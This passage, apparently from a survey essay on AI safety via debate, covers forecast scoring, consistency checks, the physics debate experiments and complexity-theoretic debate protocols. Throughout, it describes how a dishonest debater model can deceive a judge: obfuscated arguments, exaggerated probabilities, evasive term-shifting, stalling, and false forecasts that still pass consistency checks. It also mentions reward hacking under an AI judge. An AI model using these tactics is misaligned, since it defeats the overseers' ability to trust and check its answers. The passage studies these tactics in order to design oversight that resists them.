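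Before the city chooses a contractor, the debaters can treat the claim as a conditional forecast of whether the bridge will open on time if the city hires B. Paleka and colleagues let such a question resolve to "None" if the condition never comes true. Even before the city chooses, the forecast must be consistent with related forecasts that will resolve. If Alice gives B a 50% chance of getting the contract and a 60% chance of opening the bridge on time if hired, she must give a 30% chance to both happening. If she says 10%, Bob can point to the contradiction.

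But a conditional forecast isn't quite the same as a counterfactual. If the city hires B only for easy projects, most of B's bridges will open on time even if B is no better than A. Once the city has hired A, the debaters have to use similar cases as evidence, such as B's other bridges, and argue about how similar those cases are.

Claims of absence, such as "this program has no security hole", are universal, so one example can refute them. The difficulty is deciding what to believe when nobody produces one, which depends on how likely the search was to find one. Suppose the judge starts out thinking a hole is as likely as not, and Bob finds nothing. If his search would find an existing hole 90% of the time, the chance that there is one falls to 9%. If it would find one only 5% of the time, the chance is still 49%.

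So the debaters also have to argue about how good the search was. Barnes and Christiano suggest that an honest debater might persuade the judge that a mistake in its own proof would be easy to find, while a mistake in its opponent's would not. But they add that a debater may know this only from having seen many examples, and that such knowledge is hard to convey to a judge.

### Admitting ignorance

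Irving and colleagues let a debater plead ignorance if it can justify doing so, as in the 100-move game of Go. They write that "honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous", and also illustrate the rule with a much smaller game.

Two players, Max and Min, take turns choosing branches of a diagram until they reach a number. Max wants a high number and Min wants a low one. Max moves first, and some paths take three moves. The debate is about whether the result under best play is 4 or less, but the players can make only two moves.

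In one diagram, Min can always reply to Max's first move by ending the game on a 4 or a 2. That proves the claim, so Max can't justify answering "this debate is too short to tell", even though the diagram also contains longer paths. In another diagram, Max can move to a point where Min must either end the game on a 10, which is bad for Min, or continue to a third move, which the debate doesn't allow. The result under best play is 5, so the claim is false, but two moves aren't enough to show it. Max can demonstrate that by moving to this point, which justifies the "too short to tell" answer.

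Max can prove this because the diagram lists every possible move. No such diagram exists for a forecast. "Nobody can know whether the bridge will open by June" is strictly true, and the same can be said of almost every forecast, so a debater who always answers this way will never have to defend a false statement.

Developers could reduce this danger by making debaters state their ignorance as a probability and scoring it later. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes the usual measure, the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over many questions. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 50% to everything scores 0.25. If 15% of bridges open on time, someone who always says 15% scores about 0.13, so claiming complete ignorance scores worse than giving the base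 rate.

### Scoring a stated probability

Barnes and Christiano found that debaters need to be able to state probabilities, but that choosing the winner by who was closer to the truth then rewards dishonesty. In their example, the honest debater gives a claim a probability of 98%, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. The claim is true 98% of the time, and each time the dishonest debater wins because 99.99% is closer. A debater trained to win as often as possible would therefore learn to exaggerate.

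Their solution is a *proper scoring rule*, under which a forecaster expects the best score by stating its real belief. They train each debater to maximise its expected score rather than its chance of winning. One such rule, the logarithmic score, is the natural logarithm of the probability the debater gave to what actually happened. Scores closer to zero are better.

| | How often | Score for saying 98% | Score for saying 99.99% |
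|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | 98% | −0.020 | −0.0001 |
| The claim is false | 2% | −3.912 | −9.210 |
| Average | | −0.098 | −0.184 |

The honest debater is ahead by about 0.086 nats on average (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). It is slightly behind in 98 cases out of 100 and far ahead in the other two. Because its average lead comes from those rare cases, it takes about 300 such questions before its expected lead is twice the typical random variation.

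The Brier score is also proper, but here it favours the honest debater by only 0.0004. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows how an average Brier score can undervalue skill at predicting rare events. Its example has 50 questions with even odds and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but does no better than chance on the other questions scores about 0.125. A forecaster with no special knowledge of the rare events but moderate skill on the other questions gets a better score of about 0.1, since lower is better. The paper recommends reporting calibration and the logarithmic score as well.

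Scoring each probability separately can also hide what a debater knows. Barnes and Christiano describe an honest debater who is sure that claims A and B can't both be true but doesn't know which is false. If it gives each 50%, the judge may conclude that there is a 25% chance that both are true. So they have the debater give each probability assuming the earlier claims are true. The debater then says that A is 50% likely, and that B is 0% likely if A is true.

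### When no outcome arrives

A scoring rule needs an outcome, but the judge's belief can take its place if none arrives. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) uses the logarithm of that belief as the score. If a judge believes a truthful debater with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the truthful one scores higher by log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29.

If a debater's forecast is scored against the judge's final probability, a proper scoring rule rewards the debater for predicting the judge. If Alice believes 98% but expects the judge to settle on 70%, she does best by saying 70%. The judge will also miss small differences in probability. In Barnes and Christiano's physics debates, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a small claim before the honest side could win, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

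The judge's accuracy is also hard to measure. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports debates on subjective questions where neither the judge nor the debaters had a correct answer to refer to, so the researchers could not calculate how often the judge was right. Another approach is to assess the forecaster's written reasons. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) did this for people in forecasting tournaments, scoring their explanations without using the outcomes and keeping only the best-scoring forecasts on each question. Results were mixed, though a score averaged over each person's explanations improved accuracy in several conditions.

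A judge can find contradictions between forecasts without expertise and without knowing the outcome. Paleka and colleagues measured contradictions by the profit that someone betting against the forecaster could guarantee, known as a Dutch book. If a forecaster gives probability p to an event and q to its opposite, the measure is −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)). For 50% and 60% it is about 0.01, which they used as the threshold for failing a check. For 89% and 1%, which also miss 100% by 10 points, it is about 0.06, because errors near certainty are more serious.

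The researchers ran ten checks of this kind on several language models, using questions whose answers were already known. Models that contradicted themselves less also tended to forecast better. The correlation between overall inconsistency and the Brier score was 0.62 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.49 on questions made from news articles. A check on conditional probabilities had the strongest correlation, at 0.92 and 0.71, while the check on opposites gave 0.60 on one set and −0.36 on the other. Part of the correlation arises because better models do better at both tasks. The models' scores on a general knowledge test also correlated with forecasting accuracy, at 0.55 and 0.38.

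This evidence doesn't show that making a forecaster consistent makes it accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove one kind of contradiction, the forecasts didn't reliably become more accurate or more consistent on other checks. They also point out that answering 50% to every question passes three of their ten consistency checks. A liar can also pass a check with a more specific false forecast. If Alice believes an event has a 40% chance and says 70%, she only has to say 30% when Bob asks for the chance that it won't happen. Paleka and colleagues suggest letting an adversary choose the checks that it expects the forecaster to fail, as Bob does in a debate.

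In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), Yuan, Alur and colleagues made forecasts both more consistent and more accurate. They took forecasts from GPT-5.1, which could search the news, generated related questions for each one, and trained a smaller model to reconcile the answers after reading the reasoning behind them. Contradictions fell by 82% to 90%, and the Brier score improved by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. The score improved by only 2.8% when they simply moved the numbers to the nearest consistent set, and by 2.7% when they used their own method without the written reasoning. This suggests that the reasoning behind a forecast contains useful information that the number alone does not. But they trained the smaller model on questions that had already resolved, so their result doesn't show that consistency can replace known outcomes.

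### Experiments with models that discuss forecasts

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, gave groups of three models 202 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model made a forecast, read the others' forecasts and reasons, and then revised its own. Groups of three different models with the same information reduced their error, measured by the logarithmic score, by 0.020, or about 4%. Groups of three copies of one model didn't improve.

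*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on 375 questions from the betting site Polymarket. When three copies of a model debated with the same evidence, their Brier score was 0.202 (lower is better), against 0.201 for a single copy answering directly, although they picked the right side more often (73.9% against 66.7%). When each copy also had some evidence that the others lacked, the score improved to 0.178.

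If one model plays both sides of a debate about a forecast, these results suggest that the two copies may learn little from each other unless they have different evidence. But the models in both experiments cooperated, and no judge chose between them, so the experiments don't test whether a liar would win.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) included liars in groups of ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. It compared debate with a simulated betting market in which changing the price costs more as the market becomes more confident. With one liar in the group, debate was right 74.0% of the time and the market 67.6%. With nine liars, debate fell to 44.0% and the market to 59.6%, because misleading arguments spread faster than the honest model could correct them. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, so they already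 had accepted answers.

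## The view that it fails for debaters with limited computing power: obfuscated arguments

Physics puzzles, unlike forecasts, have answers that experts already know, so an honest expert who loses a debate about one can't have lost because the answer was unsettled. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI that included Barnes, Christiano and Irving had people debate such puzzles in front of judges who knew little physics. The team changed the rules whenever dishonest debaters found a trick that worked, but it had no rule against one trick, the obfuscated argument.

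### The physics debates

Barnes and colleagues worked with people to find good rules before training models with them. They compared the problem to paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which would reward lazy and wrong answers. Training a model on a layperson's ratings creates the same incentive. If some rules could make a human expert answer a layperson honestly, similar rules might work on a model that knows more physics than anyone.

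They took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need careful reasoning but little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts (it stays the same). Another question, about a Slinky, a toy spring, caused trouble. Videos showed what the spring does, but none of the debaters could explain why, and the team didn't expect debate to work when a debater's only argument for an answer is having seen it happen.

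In the first debates, the debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, and the team planned to show the transcripts to paid online workers. The team worried that these workers would rush, so they switched to clever, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The debates still didn't work reliably. The team then stopped testing whether debate was slightly better than a single explanation. If honesty has a built-in advantage, honest debaters should nearly always win, so the team now wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

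Later, the team also accepted only judges who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that they were attentive but still needed the debate.

### The tricks that new rules stopped

In free-form debates, dishonest debaters often escaped by avoiding the point. In one, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had uneven density. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and replied with a question. Judges also found it hard to keep track of which objections a debater had answered.

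The team therefore divided debates into structured rounds. Each debater supports its position with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters total, and then objects to parts of the other's argument. A debater can concede or challenge each objection, and one of the challenged objections becomes the topic of the next round. The judge decides the debate on the last round, which should be about one narrow claim. Once a weak claim is the topic, a dishonest debater can no longer steer the debate away from it.

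But debaters can't define their terms precisely in 250 characters, and dishonest debaters used this to change what they meant. Suppose a liar says there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The liar splits them into three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the second count is right but the liar has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the second count is wrong, because only 7 is left. Until the term is defined, the liar can answer an objection to one reading by claiming to have meant the other.

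The team responded with cross-examination, which it also used against the iceberg argument. In cross-examination, a debater questions a saved copy of the opponent. If the liar's copies contradict one another, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. People can't be copied, so the team devised substitutes for human debaters. In one, the debaters go back and replay the debate if an answer surprises the opponent. In another, a teammate who has read the debate only up to the disputed claim answers the question.

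Cross-examination also seemed to strengthen the theory. The 2018 theorem covered problems in PSPACE, and the new rule let the team extend it to NEXP, a larger class. This suggested that debate could establish any answer with a supporting argument whose steps a person can understand, even if the argument is exponentially long. The result still assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. The team also suspected that the new game might have no equilibrium, because each debater gains by being unpredictable to its opponent while staying consistent with its own saved copies, and the opponent is also a copy of it. Without an equilibrium, the 2018 hope that honest play is stable would be undermined.

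A third trick was stalling. If a random draw decides which debater picks the next topic, a dishonest debater can ask the same question every time it wins the draw, and the debate may never reach a claim the judge can check. Barnes and Christiano made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the next topic, so a debater who stalls loses some of its score every round. If only one debater is willing to do this, it chooses. If both are, a random draw decides, and if neither is, the debate ends.

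### A mistake that neither side can find

Barnes and colleagues already described the remaining problem in their account of the 2019 debates. In one debate, Barnes argued both sides of whether one of two pipes would squirt water further than the other. She was sure that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which says that the pressure in a fluid is lower where it flows faster. This suggested that one pipe had higher pressure and would therefore squirt water further. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure that this was wrong, but she couldn't point to the mistake.

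A judge might have preferred the argument about perpetual motion because it is simpler, but the team didn't want to rely on this. It wanted debates to end in one small claim that a layperson can assess, since comparing two whole arguments is much harder in a field the judge doesn't understand.

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano presented this as a general problem. In an obfuscated argument, a few steps are wrong, but neither debater knows which, and the argument is too long for anyone to find them by checking steps at random. A short disproof exists, and the judge might well accept it, but the search condition fails because the honest debater can't find it.

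Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them is wrong, and there is time to check only 20. If nobody knows where the mistake is, the debaters can only pick steps at random, and they have a 2% chance of including the wrong one. For a 50% chance, they would have to check 500. Halving the argument each round doesn't help if the debater has to guess which half contains the mistake. After ten rounds, the debate reaches a single random step, which has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the wrong one.

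### Why an honest argument looks the same

Now suppose that the conclusion is true and all 1,000 steps are right. The dishonest debater says that there is a mistake but that it can't tell where. The judge checks 20 steps and finds nothing wrong, as it would in 98% of debates about the flawed argument. If the judge started out 50% confident that the argument was sound, these checks should raise its confidence to only about 50.5%.

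No simple instruction to the judge solves this. The team's rule was to accept an argument if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it, so obfuscated arguments win. If judges instead reject any long argument that the opponent calls flawed, a dishonest debater can defeat every long honest argument by calling it flawed. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, a report on debate research at the AI company Anthropic, describes a third option, leaving a debate undecided if neither side makes a convincing case. This prevents the false conclusion from winning, but it also prevents a true conclusion with a long justification from winning.

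Barnes and Christiano illustrate the symmetry with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody knew. The question is whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a fast test that shows it does, and supports the test with a two-part proof: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test is always right when it reports that a number isn't prime. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it.

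As with the 600-digit number earlier, the honest debater can't tell which of the two claims is false without factoring the number. It can only argue that since its own proof is right, one of them must be wrong. The dishonest debater can make the same argument about the two parts of the honest debater's proof.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would be a problem in a real debate, because the two arguments look so different. The honest debater might persuade the judge that the opponent's failure to find a mistake is evidence for the proof. Judges could also learn to distrust arguments like the dishonest one. One reader asked why the judge couldn't simply check the whole honest proof. That is a good objection for this example, since the proof that a standard test never mistakes a prime for a composite number takes less than a page.

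They considered the physics debates more worrying. They wrote out dishonest arguments of this kind for puzzles about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, and found no easy way to locate the flaw apart from looking at every claim. They also looked for features that would give such arguments away:

- The argument doesn't follow the reasoning that led the debater to its belief. But an honest expert who relied on intuition also has to construct a different argument for the judge.
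- The argument is long, and one error could sink it. But honest arguments can be like this too. One honest argument already had about 30 claims with less than half of it written out.

In that honest argument, the largest disagreement at the end of any branch was between almost 100% and 96%. But if a dishonest debater gives each of 17 independent claims a 96% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is only 50%. The honest side therefore needed judges who were very confident about each small claim.

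### What debaters with limited computing power can establish

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust roughly what the debaters could have checked themselves. If the debaters have enough computing power to check every step, they don't need complicated rules. Both sides can write out their arguments in full, and a model that imitates a human judge can look for mistakes.

In the discussion of their post, a reader suggested something similar, with each debater first writing a detailed argument that the other could then quote and attack. Someone replied that this was close to how debate would probably run in practice, but that it would work only for arguments short enough to write down. Debate could therefore still help people check arguments too long for them to follow alone, but not the enormous arguments that the 2018 theorem covered.

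*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, shows how much work this adds. In its example, Alice can answer a question in 1,000 steps, but each step takes another 1,000 to spell out for a person, so the full explanation has a million steps. In a debate, Alice writes down her 1,000 steps, Bob points to the one he disputes, and Alice spells out only that one, which makes 2,000 steps in total. But if neither of them knows which step is wrong, Bob has to spell out all 1,000 to find it, and the debate takes as much work as the full explanation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues likewise argue that the liar's strategy takes little computation but forces the honest debater to solve a problem that is too hard to solve.

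Some long arguments avoid this problem because their conclusions hold despite a few errors. If a conclusion fails only when at least 100 of the 1,000 steps are wrong, checking 20 random steps of a failed argument will find an error about 88% of the time. Later attempts to repair debate rely on arguments of this kind. Barnes and Christiano thought that many important decisions had no justification that was either short enough or robust enough.

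Their reason was that experts know much more than they can prove to a layperson. A mechanic who hears a rattle and blames a worn wheel bearing may be right nine times out of ten, because she has heard hundreds of worn bearings. To prove it to the driver step by step, she would have to explain how each part of the car vibrates and rule out the others, which she has never needed to do and might get wrong. If a dishonest opponent makes a long argument about vibration, she can tell by ear that the conclusion is false, but not which step is.

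A model might be in the same position. It might have learned concepts that answer a question quickly but don't help it to find a mistake in an argument that avoids those concepts. Barnes and Christiano describe two ways this can happen:

- Every argument that a person could follow is so long and awkward that the model can't reliably spot errors in it. This is a failure of search.
- Some arguments do match the model's concepts, and it would notice any mistake in them, but it can't convince the judge of this. This is a failure of recognition.

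One reader proposed that the honest debater could start a second debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. According to one reply, this is the obvious next step, but the expert's evidence might be a feeling, gained from doing many physics problems, that the approach is messy. A judge can't check that feeling. The same reply suggested that debate is probably poor at supervising knowledge that comes from patterns in data. Barnes and Christiano were therefore also looking for ways to decide when to trust what a model has learned from data, instead of making it prove each answer. Barnes discussed one of these, called imitative generalization, in an interview with Filan (2021).

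### How strong the evidence is

The evidence for obfuscated arguments came from a small group of researchers and contractors. Barnes and Christiano wrote that, as far as they could tell, dishonest debaters could construct such arguments for every physics question they were studying. They published examples but no figure for how often the arguments won. A reader asked whether they had shown the transcripts to other experts, who might have found the flaws, and the reply was "Not systematically". The reader also wondered whether the result was specific to physics. But people may not be naturally good at making such arguments, and models might be better.

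Barnes and Christiano credit Irving and others with pointing out, several years before, that the best strategy might take more computation than the debaters have. They added the observation that, in ordinary language, a dishonest debater can *frequently* create this situation in a way that is hard to tell from honest play. If they are right, obfuscation is a fairly general strategy, not a difficulty limited to unusual questions such as factoring.

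Comments on the 2024 post question how widely its argument applies. One points out that an obfuscated argument must spread its errors thinly over many steps, which is easy in factoring but may often be hard elsewhere. For example, a model that has learned to translate from patterns in text might struggle to invent a false translation that doesn't soon contradict itself. Another comment suggests that weaker cases are common. When the task is to find the best option, Alice may know that more work would turn up a better answer, but a judge can test for this by giving Bob more time and seeing if the verdict changes. Factoring is unusual because partial work reveals almost nothing.

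Researchers still treat the problem as serious. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists it among the unsolved problems of debate, and Li and colleagues call it a "major obstacle" for earlier theory. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. One claim in that argument is that debate gives nearly the same answers as the slower process it stands in for. The paper names obfuscated arguments as the main way this claim could fail.

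No one seems to have published a measurement of how often debates between AI models end this way. In *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of a research agenda, the British government's AI Security Institute asks researchers to build a dataset of questions on which a dishonest system could succeed with an obfuscated argument. Without such a dataset, a debate experiment can go well simply because its questions are too simple for a dishonest debater to hide a mistake.

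*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post on a Google DeepMind alignment blog, gives evidence that is hard to interpret. When the researchers trained a single model on mathematics problems with an AI judge, the judge's rewards kept rising, but the model's accuracy peaked early and then fell. Training with debate reduced this problem. The result is mildly encouraging, because accuracy would probably have suffered if hiding mistakes had been a reliable way to win. But when a mathematics problem has a known answer, an opponent may be able to check every step of the solution, so the debaters may have had no way to hide mistakes.

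In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) came closer to a direct test by training small language models under rules that Brown-Cohen and colleagues had designed to prevent obfuscation. The models debated questions about long passages of text. One broke an answer into sub-claims, and the other estimated how likely each was to be true. The training failed. The second model's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the first often produced sub-claims that had little to do with the answer.

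Guan and Hou kept the debates shallow, included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, and did not measure obfuscation. Their result therefore shows that small models are hard to train under these rules, but not whether a capable dishonest model could win with an obfuscated argument. They recommend testing for that only once training is stable.

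## The view that rules can restore it, part one: limiting the honest debater's work

An obfuscated argument works because the honest debater can't check every step. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues studied the easier case in which the honest debater can check every step but the judge can't. They found rules that let them prove a version of the 2018 claim for questions whose full justification is short enough to write down.

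In slides for a 2024 conference talk, Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed four challenges for the earlier theory. Human judgement is noisy, it is expensive, real debaters don't have unlimited computing power, and it "should be harder to lie, than to refute a lie". The last of these was a question for experiments in 2018, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues make it a design requirement. An honest debater with limited computing time must usually beat even a liar with unlimited computing power. They limit the honest debater's time because otherwise someone could design rules under which an honest model wins only by trying every possible solution, which no real model could do.

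### The rules on a small example

Suppose a company's policy is to retrain its staff if at least three of last month's six complaints were about rudeness. Deciding whether a complaint is about rudeness takes human judgement, but counting the complaints doesn't. Alice says the policy requires retraining, and Bob says it doesn't. Only complaints 1 and 3 are about rudeness, so Bob is right.

1. Alice works through the whole policy and writes down the result of every step.
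2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, given the steps before it.
3. The judge checks that step and nothing else. If it is wrong, Bob wins. Otherwise Alice wins.

| Complaint | Alice's answer: about rudeness? | Alice's running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1 |
| 2 | No | 1 |
| 3 | Yes | 2 |
| 4 | Yes | 3 |
| 5 | No | 3 |
| 6 | No | 3 |

Bob names Alice's answer on complaint 4. The judge reads the complaint, sees that it is about a late delivery, and Alice loses. Her later totals are also too high, but each follows correctly from the one before, so Bob couldn't have won by naming one of those. He has to find the step where the error came in.

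Alice could have answered "no" on complaint 4 and written 3 anyway, but Bob would have named the addition as the false step. She can't get to 3 without a false step, so a short disproof always exists. If Alice were right and Bob were lying, every step he could name would pass the check. With 10,000 complaints, the judge would still read only one, though Alice and Bob would each have to read them all.

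The rules also work when Alice has to choose the method herself. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher could give Alice a plan to find the studies, drop any with clear flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the rest. Or the researcher could leave the plan to Alice, who then has to write it out and justify each step before carrying it out. Bob can attack any step in the justification or the execution. This extends the rules to problems whose solutions people could check given enough time, which form a version of the class NP in which some checks are human judgements.

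### How much work each side does

Let T be the number of steps Alice would need to answer the question if she didn't have to convince anyone. S is the amount of memory that takes, and *l* is the length of one question put to a person. Leaving out constant factors, the costs are:

| Rules | Honest debater's work | Judge's work | Questions put to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2018 game | No limit | Some power of the question's length | Up to some power of T |
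| Alice gives midpoints and Bob picks a half | T log T | S log T | A fixed number |
| Alice writes out every step | T log T | *l* log T | A fixed number |
| Alice writes out every step, and people disagree | K²T log T | K² + *l* log T | K² |

K measures how sensitive the result is to small changes in people's answers. The log T factors come mostly from keeping track of the position in a long list of steps, which takes about 20 binary digits for a million steps. The last column matters most. If people's answers are consistent, a debate about a thousand-page contract takes no more human judgements than one about a ten-page contract.

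*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the result as a proof that lying is harder "in the sense of computational complexity", meaning that no amount of computation lets a liar win reliably, while an honest debater needs only slightly more than it would take to answer the question. The result doesn't show that making up a lie takes more effort than refuting it. In the complaints example, Alice only had to write "yes" instead of "no", while Bob had to go through the complaints himself to find the lie.

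The count of human judgements includes only the questions that the judge asks people. Alice and Bob also need to know what people would say about each complaint, but the model lets them predict this without asking anyone. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the debaters can predict accurately, but not that they report their predictions honestly. They list the accuracy assumption among the open problems, since real systems may not predict that well.

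In this model, the right answer is whatever the policy would give if people answered every question in it. If most people would mistake a sarcastic complaint for praise, the correct entry is "no", and a debater who explains the sarcasm loses. The proof therefore establishes two of the three conditions behind the 2018 claim, existence and search, but assumes the third, recognition. The 2024 slides leave for future work the risk that debaters will exploit questions people systematically get wrong.

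Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use debate differently after training. Irving and colleagues had suggested that developers could then take the first answer and skip the argument. In the newer proposal, the debate continues without people, and the user trusts Alice's answer unless Bob objects. If Bob has stopped looking for errors because Alice made so few in training, nobody will notice when he misses one.

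### When people disagree

People often disagree about whether a complaint is about rudeness, so a single check can go against an honest debater by chance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore have Alice state how likely a person is to say "yes". A random draw then decides which answer the debate uses.

Neither side can rig the draw. A copy of each debater picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's choice. The debaters add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part of the sum. If the copies pick 0.85 and 0.40, the result is 0.25. If Alice had put the chance of "yes" at 30%, the answer then counts as "yes" because 0.25 is below 0.30. The result is truly random as long as one of the two numbers is.

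Bob can stop the debate at any step if he thinks Alice's probability is wrong. In the caffeine example, Alice leaves out a study and says there is a ¾ chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. Bob objects, and the judge asks a number of people whether they find one. If close to three-quarters of them do, Alice wins.

Small errors can still add up. Suppose a manager gets a bonus only if none of 1,000 complaints is about rudeness, and none is. If Alice raises the chance of "yes" on every complaint from 0 to 0.1%, no single number looks wrong, but the chance of a bonus falls from 100% to 37%. Here K is about 1,000, because a small change in the chance of "yes" on each complaint can change the chance of a bonus by about a thousand times as much. If the bonus depended instead on whether fewer than half of the complaints were about rudeness, and people said "yes" to about 10% of them,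 K would be just over 2.

The number of human judgements grows with K², so the method saves work only if K is well below the square root of T. The method would take far more judgements for the strict bonus rule than reading every complaint. The contract example that motivates this research has the same form, since every passage has to be right.

Even when K is 1, the fixed number is very large. The published rules have the judge collect 192 × 150² × ln 100 answers to the disputed question, or about 20 million. The constants seem to have been chosen more to simplify the proof than to make the debate efficient. The researchers also checked a version of the theorem with different constants in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. The result shows how the work grows, but it isn't an estimate of how much work a debate would take.

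The guarantee for noisy judgements is also weaker. An honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, though the underlying procedure only has to be right two-thirds of the time. If each debate were right exactly 60% of the time, it would take the majority verdict of about 65 debates to be right 95% of the time.

### Why the proof has to treat people as a black box

All these proofs treat the person as an oracle, which the debaters and the judge can question without seeing how it reaches its answers. A proof *relativises* if it still works when everyone involved can consult such an oracle. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) quotes a rule of thumb from the alignment team at the British AI Security Institute that, to be relevant to AI safety, "an interactive proof result must relativize".

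Some of the best-known results about checking a powerful prover don't relativise, including Shamir's result about a single prover and PSPACE, mentioned earlier. His proof turns logic into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "x and y" becomes x × y, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). The judge then tries other numbers. For x = 3 and y = 5, the second formula gives −7, which is neither true nor false in this scheme. But two different formulas of this kind rarely agree at a randomly chosen point, so a single random test will usually expose a prover who misreports what a long formula adds up to.

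The trick fails if part of the formula is a lawyer's opinion. She can tell the judge whether a clause is fair, but she can't say what she would think if one of the binary digits that encode the clause were a 5. Debate doesn't need the trick, because Alice and Bob narrow their disagreement to one ordinary question, which the judge asks the lawyer.

Having only one prover is a disadvantage even without this trick. Suppose one clause in a 10,000-clause contract is bad, and Alice says that all of them are fine. A judge who reads 100 clauses at random has a 1% chance of finding the bad one. If Bob has read the contract, he can name the bad clause, and the judge needs to read only that one. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the real case of Robert Moses, who never held elected office but drafted New York laws in which a few key phrases gave him great power, which the legislators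 who voted for them didn't notice. The post's remedy is an "anti-Robert Moses" who knows the law equally well.

According to Chen and colleagues, other researchers have proved that no method with a single prover can work efficiently for every computation that uses a black box. This is because, as in the contract example, the judge has to check every answer if the result depends on all of them being right. Chen and colleagues still prefer to avoid debate because, they say, it assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful. The 2023 theorem doesn't quite assume that. It shows that the honest side has a winning strategy, but doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

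Their alternative applies to computations whose result stays the same even if a small share of the answers is wrong. As with the error-tolerant arguments in the previous section, a judge can catch a false result by checking a small random sample, without Bob. They suggest giving other tasks the same tolerance by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. That helps against scattered mistakes, but much less against a deliberate liar. If nine people judge each of the 10,000 clauses, Alice can hide the bad clause by misreporting five of the 90,000 answers.

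*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proposes another way to do without Bob. Whoever answers a question digitally signs the answer, so Alice can't misquote it and nobody has to ask again. This suits answers that come from a database or a laboratory. It is less useful for saving human effort, because people would have to give and sign all 10,000 opinions. In a debate, Alice and Bob predict the opinions and a person gives only the disputed one.

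Treating people as a black box also limits what debate can do. Li and colleagues argue that researchers must assume more about human judgement for debate to handle a wider range of problems.

### How much the judge has to read

A person who is asked only one question may still have to read a lot to answer it. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues counted the bits of the question and the debate that a judge has to look at. A judge can check a written-out calculation by reading the location of the disputed step and three more bits, as the section on counting primes explained.

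They also proved that the judge can't do much better. If a judge reads 10 bits, choosing each one based on those before it, there are only 1,023 different places the judge could read. So if the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge has to read about 20 bits. The light with switches is an example, because any one switch can reverse the answer. Letting the judge choose bits at random, and be wrong up to a third of the time, saves at most three bits.

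The paper's headline figure of around 20 bits for a million-bit question, however hard the question is, is the minimum. The upper bound depends on the length of the calculation that Alice writes out, but it is still only about 43 bits for a calculation of a trillion steps. It would be hard to prove that any particular problem needs much more than the minimum. Proving that a problem in NP needs just six more bits would also prove that it needs larger logic circuits than anyone has yet proved necessary for such a problem.

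The bits the judge reads are not human judgements. If Bob disputes complaint 4,117 out of 10,000, about 14 of those bits only give the complaint's number. The person then makes one judgement, whether the complaint concerns rudeness, and has to read the whole complaint to make it.

The proof also needs a judge whose reasoning Alice can write out as a calculation, which she can't do for a person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many bits it would take with limited debaters, or with a person or a large language model as the judge.

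### Arguments too long to write out

The 2023 rules require Alice to write down every step in a form people can judge, and Bob must be able to check them all. The 2018 theorem had no such requirement, and Li and colleagues say the 2023 method covers "a more limited class of problems".

One could object that some of what AI systems do can't be broken into steps that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* answers with the *extended Church–Turing thesis*, the conjecture that a simple standard computer can imitate any other computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. A person's judgement and a model's reasoning are both computations, so a version of the reasoning that a person carries out should be at most polynomially longer. But carrying it out may not show the person whether the answer is right. They could check every multiplication inside a neural network and learn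 only what the network's answer was.

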